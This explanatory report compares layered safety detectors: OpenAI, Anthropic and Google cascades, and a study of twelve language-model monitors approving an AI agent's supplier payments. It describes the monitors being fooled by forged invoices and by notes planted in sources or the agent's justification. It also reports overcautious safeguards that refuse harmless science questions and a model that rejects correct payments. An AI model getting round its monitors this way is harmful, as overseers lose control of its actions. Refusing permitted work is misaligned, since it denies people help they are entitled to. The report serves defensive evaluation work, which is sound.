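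Suppose a system receives a million harmless messages, 20,000 of them about biology, and that the reasoning monitor, if it read them all, would wrongly flag 5% of the biology messages and one in 10,000 of the others. That makes 1,000 false flags on biology and 98 elsewhere. With the recall and precision in the table, the topic classifier would pass on about 26,000 messages, 19,200 of them about biology. It would remove nearly all of the 98 false flags but only about 40 of the 1,000, leaving about 960 in total. False flags would fall by an eighth, and the reasoning monitor would read only 2.6% of the messages.

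The topic classifier's 96% is its recall on all biology, and OpenAI chose its threshold to reach at least 95% on that test. Dangerous content might be easier to recognise as biology, because it names pathogens and laboratory methods, or harder, because an attacker has disguised it. The product of the two classifiers' recall figures, 80%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much dangerous content the monitor catches.

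OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a different and much harder set, which included attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases that biology experts had labelled. A monitor that catches 83.8% of these may well catch a larger share of ordinary dangerous requests. Multiplying the two figures would be valid only if the second were the monitor's recall on the dangerous content that the first tier passes on.

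Precision is even less suitable for multiplying, because it depends on how common the target content is in each test set. For the topic classifier, a precision of 73.7% would mean a false-flag rate of about 0.35% if 1% of the test messages were about biology, but 3.8% if 10% were. The reasoning monitor's precision of 64.7% likewise depends on the mix of harmful and harmless cases in OpenAI's test. OpenAI says it gave up some precision to catch more dangerous content, and that the monitor will sometimes block safe uses.

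Even recall and false-flag rates measured on the same prompts can mislead if developers test each safeguard separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of single safeguards implied a refusal rate of 90% on 400 OR-Bench prompts, but the combined safeguards refused 398 of them. Unlike some of those safeguards, OpenAI's tiers don't rewrite prompts or answers, so they are less likely to affect each other.

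Cunningham and colleagues contrast their cascade with OpenAI's because Anthropic's first stage screens for attempts to get around safeguards rather than for a topic. This makes it better at identifying danger, but also more likely to make the same mistakes as the second stage.

### Google's two-threshold cascade

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a cascade that screens for requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe classifies the clearest cases alone and passes the rest to a language model, so the cascade isn't a strict AND rule either.

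The researchers chose detectors' thresholds by minimising a weighted error on a separate set of requests. A false flag on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false flag on a security question that resembles one. One such question asks how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau. The probe they selected and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as the language model, had quite different error rates on these kinds of harmless request:

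| Harmless requests | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

An AND rule would flag at most 6.7% of the security questions, and about 0.9% if the two detectors erred independently. The true figure depends on how many questions both would flag. There is some reason to expect a lot of overlap, because the probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second detector is Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Agentic Security* (2026) models a second stage that repeats the first stage's mistakes some of the time and is independent otherwise. If it always repeats them, the second stage adds nothing, and two prompts to the same model are "one detector with extra latency". A trained probe differs more from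 a prompted model than two prompts do from each other, so Google's pair should do better than a single detector.

Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. A cascade that cost roughly a fiftieth as much to run as Flash also had a lower error than Flash. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to the language model raised the overall error. Requiring the language model to confirm every flag would lose some cases where a confident probe is right and the language model is wrong.

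These results helped Google put probes into the versions of Gemini that people use. Kramár and colleagues describe the deployment of probes specifically, so the full cascade may not be in use.

A similar design in cybersecurity research was no more accurate than its second stage alone. In *CT0* (2026), a fast classifier scores requests and passes those with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 to a slower judge. The cascade caught 94.4% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 14.8% of harmless ones, and it used the judge on about a third of the 2,210 requests. On a subset of 510 requests, the judge alone caught 96.7% at the same false-flag rate. *CT0* concludes that "the cascade's value is cost", which also fits Anthropic's experience.

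### Newer safeguards in 2026

The January refusal rates for Constitutional Classifiers++ probably describe an older system than the one Anthropic runs now. In October 2026, Anthropic reported testing three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons through public bounties between April and September. An automated attacker matched or beat the best human submission on all eight questions against all three generations. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The low attack success rates in the table above came from human attackers, so they may now be too optimistic.

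False flags have also become more noticeable because Anthropic deliberately made Claude Fable 5's safeguards broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported in June 2026 that the question "What is protein?" made Anthropic's system switch to a weaker model. The same question worked normally a short time later.

Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* attributes the drop to the safeguards. If the safeguards caused the whole drop, they changed the outcome on at least 37% of the questions. A refusal rate of 0.05% on general traffic is consistent with a rate hundreds of times higher on science questions, especially since the two rates came from classifiers with different settings. But a chemist choosing a model would learn very little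 from the general-traffic rate.

A second detector wouldn't prevent many of these flags. When Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier's rules in August, it allowed more questions about symptoms and laboratory results but kept sending toxicology questions to the weaker Claude Opus 5. The toxicology student's question about ricin could therefore still set off the classifier, and a second classifier trained on the same rules should flag it too. The August change cut biology fallbacks by 85%, whereas refusals fell by 5% after Anthropic added a first stage to its exchange classifier. These percentages measure different things on different products, but they suggest that the policy can matter more than the number of classifiers.

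Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin around hacking because the new model was better at it.

OpenAI describes two kinds of safeguards for GPT-5.6. One scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe answers as the model writes them. The other consists of automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across several conversations. A harmless question that triggers the first won't necessarily trigger the second, which can also use the person's earlier questions.

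## Giving the two detectors different evidence

A person's earlier questions might show that a question about how ricin kills cells is part of a week of toxicology homework, but a detector that reads only the latest message can't use them. Giving two detectors different evidence is one way to reduce the errors they share. Developers can also train them on separate data, build them on different models, have them answer different questions, or pair a learned classifier with fixed rules.

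| Difference between the detectors | Errors it can keep apart | Errors they probably still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training examples from one collection | Accidents of which examples each one learned from | Wrong labels and gaps that run through the collection |
| Model family | Quirks of one base model | Mistakes that most language models make |
| Question | False flags on inputs that meet only one condition for harm | False flags on inputs that meet one condition and resemble the other |
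| Fixed rules beside a learned classifier | Learned reactions to tone or suspicious words | Mistakes caused by a false record that both read |
| Evidence | Mistakes caused by one misleading record | Mistakes caused by text that both still read |

Each difference works only against errors with a matching cause, just as Schenker's choice of frequencies worked only against harmonics.

### Separate data and different models

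Jiang and colleagues' results with image networks suggest that splitting one training set between two detectors does little to make their errors differ. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports that image classifiers trained on separate samples from one collection agree with each other about as often as each is right. If this held for detectors, which have only two possible answers, each would repeat about half of the other's errors, however accurate they were.

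Data that someone else collected in a different way can help more. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined a standard image model with one trained on captioned images from the web. The models were right 76.5% and 75.5% of the time on their own, and 83.4% of the time together.

Using models from different companies is a less reliable way to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues predicted that judges from the same model family would share more errors than judges from different families. This held on one dataset, but on the other, three Gemini models had an average error correlation of 0.40, slightly lower than the 0.42 among leading models from different companies. Giving judges different styles of prompt made no difference on the first dataset.

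Models that differ more seem to share fewer errors. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compares large language models with RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained for the specific labelling task. On average, two large models both mislabelled 52% of the documents that at least one of them mislabelled. The figure was 24% when one of the pair was RoBERTa. If the two models in each pair made equally many errors, one large model would repeat about 68% of another's errors, and RoBERTa would repeat about 39% of a large model's. Anthropic's probe and classifier are a similar kind of pair, and their scores correlated less than those of two classifiers.

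A small overlap between two models' errors can be misleading if one model makes many more errors than the other. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026), a small classifier of product reviews shared only about 24% of its errors with each of three large models. But at least one model was right on 98.0% of reviews, while the best single model was right on 96.2% to 96.8%. Counting an error only when every model made it would therefore remove less than half of the best model's errors. The small classifier probably made most of the errors that weren't shared.

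### Different questions and different inputs

An AND rule suits two detectors that answer different questions only if harm requires both conditions, as with OpenAI's filter for biology and its check for danger. It would be a mistake if one detector checked whether a payment was going to the wrong account and the other checked whether the invoice had already been paid. Either fault is a reason to stop the payment, but the rule would let through a duplicate payment to the right account.

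Two detectors may make correlated errors even if part of their input differs. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained eight models to predict house prices in California, leaving a different variable out of each. The errors of every pair were still moderately to strongly correlated, because any two models shared most of their inputs, and those were enough to produce similar predictions.

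Records that seem separate can also have a common origin. If a company's accounting system copies bank details from a supplier's website every night, a false account number on the website will soon be in both places. To allow for this, *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) proposes counting the smallest number of independently controlled places that an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all support for a fact. The website and the accounting system would count as one.

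### Twelve detectors checking payments

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested giving detectors different sources of evidence. An AI agent proposes to pay a supplier and attaches a short justification. Each detector compares the payment with one of three sources: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's entry in the company's accounting system, or the supplier's own website. Any one of these is enough to check the account and the amount. The payments and suppliers were fictional.

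The twelve detectors, which Zanolini calls monitors, pair each of four small models with each of the three sources. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B. A detector either approves a payment or withholds approval. Withholding approval from a correct payment is a false flag, and approving a fraudulent one is a miss.

An attacker could forge a source or plant a note, either in a source or in the justification, which all twelve detectors read. Some attacks aimed to get a fraud approved, and others to get a correct payment blocked. Zanolini ran a pilot with 2,200 test cases and then a confirmation study with 6,560 new ones, including new payments and attack texts. Zanolini pre-registered both studies, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for passing in advance.

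Zanolini calculated the correlation φ between the mistakes of each of the 66 pairs of detectors under attack, then measured how well a shared source or a shared model family predicted φ. In the pilot, φ had a rank correlation of 0.746 with sharing a source and −0.099 with sharing a family. Zanolini added the source-only comparison after seeing the pilot's data, but the confirmation study gave similar figures of 0.698 and 0.010.

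The design guarantees part of this result. A forged invoice reaches only the four detectors that read invoices, so those four were bound to fail together more often. It is more informative that attackers had almost no other way to get a fraud approved. In the pilot, notes in the justification produced one approval of a fraud in 4,320 attempts. In the confirmation study, no such note led any model family to approve frauds even half the time, although the attacker could now see how close most models came to approving.

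We can also learn little about ordinary false flags from the correlations. In a check before the pilot, each detector rejected at most three of 20 correct payments that nobody had attacked. Those are too few rejections to establish whether detectors with the same source tend to reject the same payments.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini's preferred rule approves a payment if the detectors that approve it have read at least two different sources. With three sources, the rule blocks a payment only if, for at least two of them, every detector that read the source withholds approval. This agreement rule counts sources, so four models rejecting the same invoice don't count as four separate objections.

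Two of the attacks show why counting votes works badly. One kind of note made Llama, Qwen and Ministral reject correct payments whichever source they read, leaving only the approvals of the three Gemma detectors, one for each source. A forged invoice could get four approvals for a fraud, all from detectors that read the invoice. Any simple vote threshold low enough to let the correct payment through with three approvals also lets the fraud through with four. The two-source rule decides both cases correctly.

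Weighted votes can do better by giving more weight to detectors that have been accurate before. Zanolini chose each voting rule's settings on half of the attacks and tested it on the other half:

| Condition for approving a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Enough votes, weighted by past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
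| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

The two-source rule blocked about an eighth as many correct payments as the best voting rule while approving the same share of frauds. The difference in the share of correct payments blocked was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 9.8). Zanolini also ran four tests on attacks aimed at a model family whose attacks had not been used to choose the settings. The difference was smaller in these tests, at 3.6 to 5.3 points, and in three of them it fell below the 5-point minimum Zanolini had set in advance.

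Many of the blocked payments were under attack, in proportions that Zanolini chose. A company whose payments were rarely attacked could not expect the same 0.9% or the same eightfold advantage over voting.

Like any rule that needs agreement to block something, the two-source rule is vulnerable to single misses. Once an attacker has forged an invoice that convinces the detectors that read it, one mistaken approval from any of the other eight detectors lets the fraud through. This was rare in the study, partly because Zanolini had improved the detectors' instructions before testing any attacks. Under the original instructions, Llama approved six of 20 obvious frauds when reading the accounting record and three of 20 when reading the website. At those rates, between 30% and 45% of frauds with a convincing forged invoice would have passed.

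Zanolini also tried requiring at least two approvals from outside any single source. This stopped every fraud in the test but blocked 13.2% of correct payments. Adding another reader for each source makes it harder to block a correct payment by mistake, but it also adds a detector that might approve a fraud.

### Text that every detector reads

Separate sources don't help if an attacker can influence all the detectors through something else they read. In Zanolini's study, they all read the agent's justification. A false warning about the supplier in that justification could make detectors reject a correct payment, even when the account and amount matched their source.

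The models varied greatly in how easily such notes influenced them. The confirmation study included 38 notes written to make one or two of the model families reject correct payments. All 38 made Ministral reject at least half of the payments, whichever family the attacker had targeted. Seventeen did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma, the smallest model.

Larger models weren't always more resistant. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger open model, rejected 45% of the correct payments when Zanolini reused notes from the pilot on it. With three DeepSeek detectors, one for each source, even the best rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments in the test. In a small trial, turning on the model's reasoning stopped the notes in the justification from working. But with reasoning on, when false notices of a changed bank account were planted in a source, that source's reader approved all 15 frauds,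 compared with four without it.

The reused notes had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, but Gemini 4 Argon blocked one correct payment because of a note planted on the supplier's website. Zanolini then had DeepSeek write notes specifically against Opus, and none changed any of 640 decisions. With models this resistant, neither the two-source rule nor a two-out-of-three vote made any errors, so counting sources brought no further benefit.

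However, Opus sometimes rejected correct payments because of a stray sentence in the invoice. When Zanolini used a small Llama model to write the attacks, the model refused once, and its refusal ended up in the invoice e-mail as the attack text. Opus took this as a sign of tampering. In a follow-up test, it rejected 30% of correct payments when the invoice contained the refusal, and none when it contained a neutral sentence. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none in either case.

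The two-source rule limits the damage from this kind of caution, because a suspicious-looking invoice affects only its readers. Even if the invoice and the website both looked suspicious and Opus rejected 30% of payments on each, the rule would block only 9% of payments, as long as the reader of the accounting record approved and the two rejections were independent. The rejections might not be independent, because the same model would be judging the same payment twice.

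The simplest remedy for notes in the justification is to hide the justification from the detectors. When Zanolini did this, no note raised any model's false rejection rate more than five percentage points above its normal level. This result was almost certain, since the detectors no longer received the notes, but it confirms that the notes had reached them through the justification. Hiding the justification also means the detectors lose any honest explanation the agent gives.

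### The worst-case test that failed

A rule with a low average rate of blocked payments may still fail against some attacks, so Zanolini pre-registered a stricter test for the twelve detectors. For each pair of one attack that gets frauds approved and one that gets correct payments blocked, at least one detector must withstand both. Otherwise, the two attacks can produce exactly the same approvals, and no rule can decide both cases correctly.

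One note, written to fool Gemma, made ten of the twelve detectors reject at least half of the correct payments. The other two, Qwen and Gemma, were both reading the invoice, and a forged invoice could lead them to approve a fraud. If only these two approve, their answers don't reveal whether the payment is correct or fraudulent. Under the plan fixed in advance, Zanolini had to report the worst-case claim for these detectors as a negative result.

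The two-source rule still did better than voting when each rule faced the attacks in the study that hurt it most. It blocked 10% of correct payments, compared with 60% for the weighted vote and 100% for a simple majority.

Adding a rule engine fixed the failure. This program only compares the payment's fields with the accounting record, so a persuasive note has no effect on it. The rule engine and the two invoice readers all approved the payment despite the note that had broken the original group, and the payment went through because their approvals covered two sources. The larger group passed the worst-case test for every attack Zanolini measured. With this group, the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best voting rule.

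A rule engine can still be wrong if someone forges the record it reads. To withstand an attacker who can forge one record and persuade every language model, a company would need three detectors that can't be persuaded, each with its own record. Zanolini acknowledges that if all three sources were structured records, three rule engines could check these payments without a language model. Language models are useful here when the account number has to be found in an e-mail or on a web page.

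The study covers only facts that independent records can confirm. A correctly addressed payment requested from an employee's hacked account would pass every check. Many other tasks have no records to compare. A chatbot, for example, usually has no record to confirm that the person asking about ricin is a toxicology student, so two detectors have to judge much the same text. Zanolini expects the approach to suit refunds and changes of address, but hasn't tested it on them.

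### A learned detector beside a parser

Fixed rules are useful alongside a learned classifier when they check something the classifier doesn't. A keyword filter for "kill" and a classifier that has learned to associate the word with harm would both wrongly flag a programmer asking how to kill a process.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) paired a learned detector with a hand-written parser that worked very differently. The task used GPT-2 small, an old language model, and sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". The learned detector read a feature of the model's activations that becomes strong when a particular name is the right ending. The parser looked for the name that appeared twice and chose the other name.

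The learned detector wrongly fired on 1% of negative examples in ordinary test sentences, 3% when Munigety changed the places and objects, and 4% when the sentences had a different structure. The parser never did. Requiring both to fire gave no false flags and full recall in all three tests.

This result can't show what agreement adds, because the parser alone also had no false flags and full recall. Two detectors that must agree can't raise more false flags than either one alone, so the pair was certain to have none. Replacing the learned detector with one that fired on every input would have given the same result. Munigety attributes the success to the two detectors' errors being uncorrelated, but their correlation (φ) is undefined when one detector makes no errors. The parser's perfect score is unsurprising, since Munigety had written it for the sentence structures used in the test.

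A second analysis assumed that the parser would fail on 5% of real queries. Requiring agreement then limited recall to 94%. The learned detector alone, with a stricter threshold, reached 99% recall with a false-flag rate that rounded to zero. Munigety assumed that 2% of queries contained an error and that missing one cost $50. At those rates, the pair's misses would cost at least $60 per 1,000 queries, while the total cost of using the learned detector alone was $8.96. (Munigety also states that AND becomes the better choice when misses are much more expensive than false flags, but the paper's own cost formula implies the opposite.)

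Even this analysis assumed the parser's failures instead of observing them, so it can't show whether the two detectors fail on the same sentences. A better test would use sentences that the parser parses incorrectly, perhaps because they contain a third name or a quotation, and count how many of the parser's false flags the learned detector also raises.
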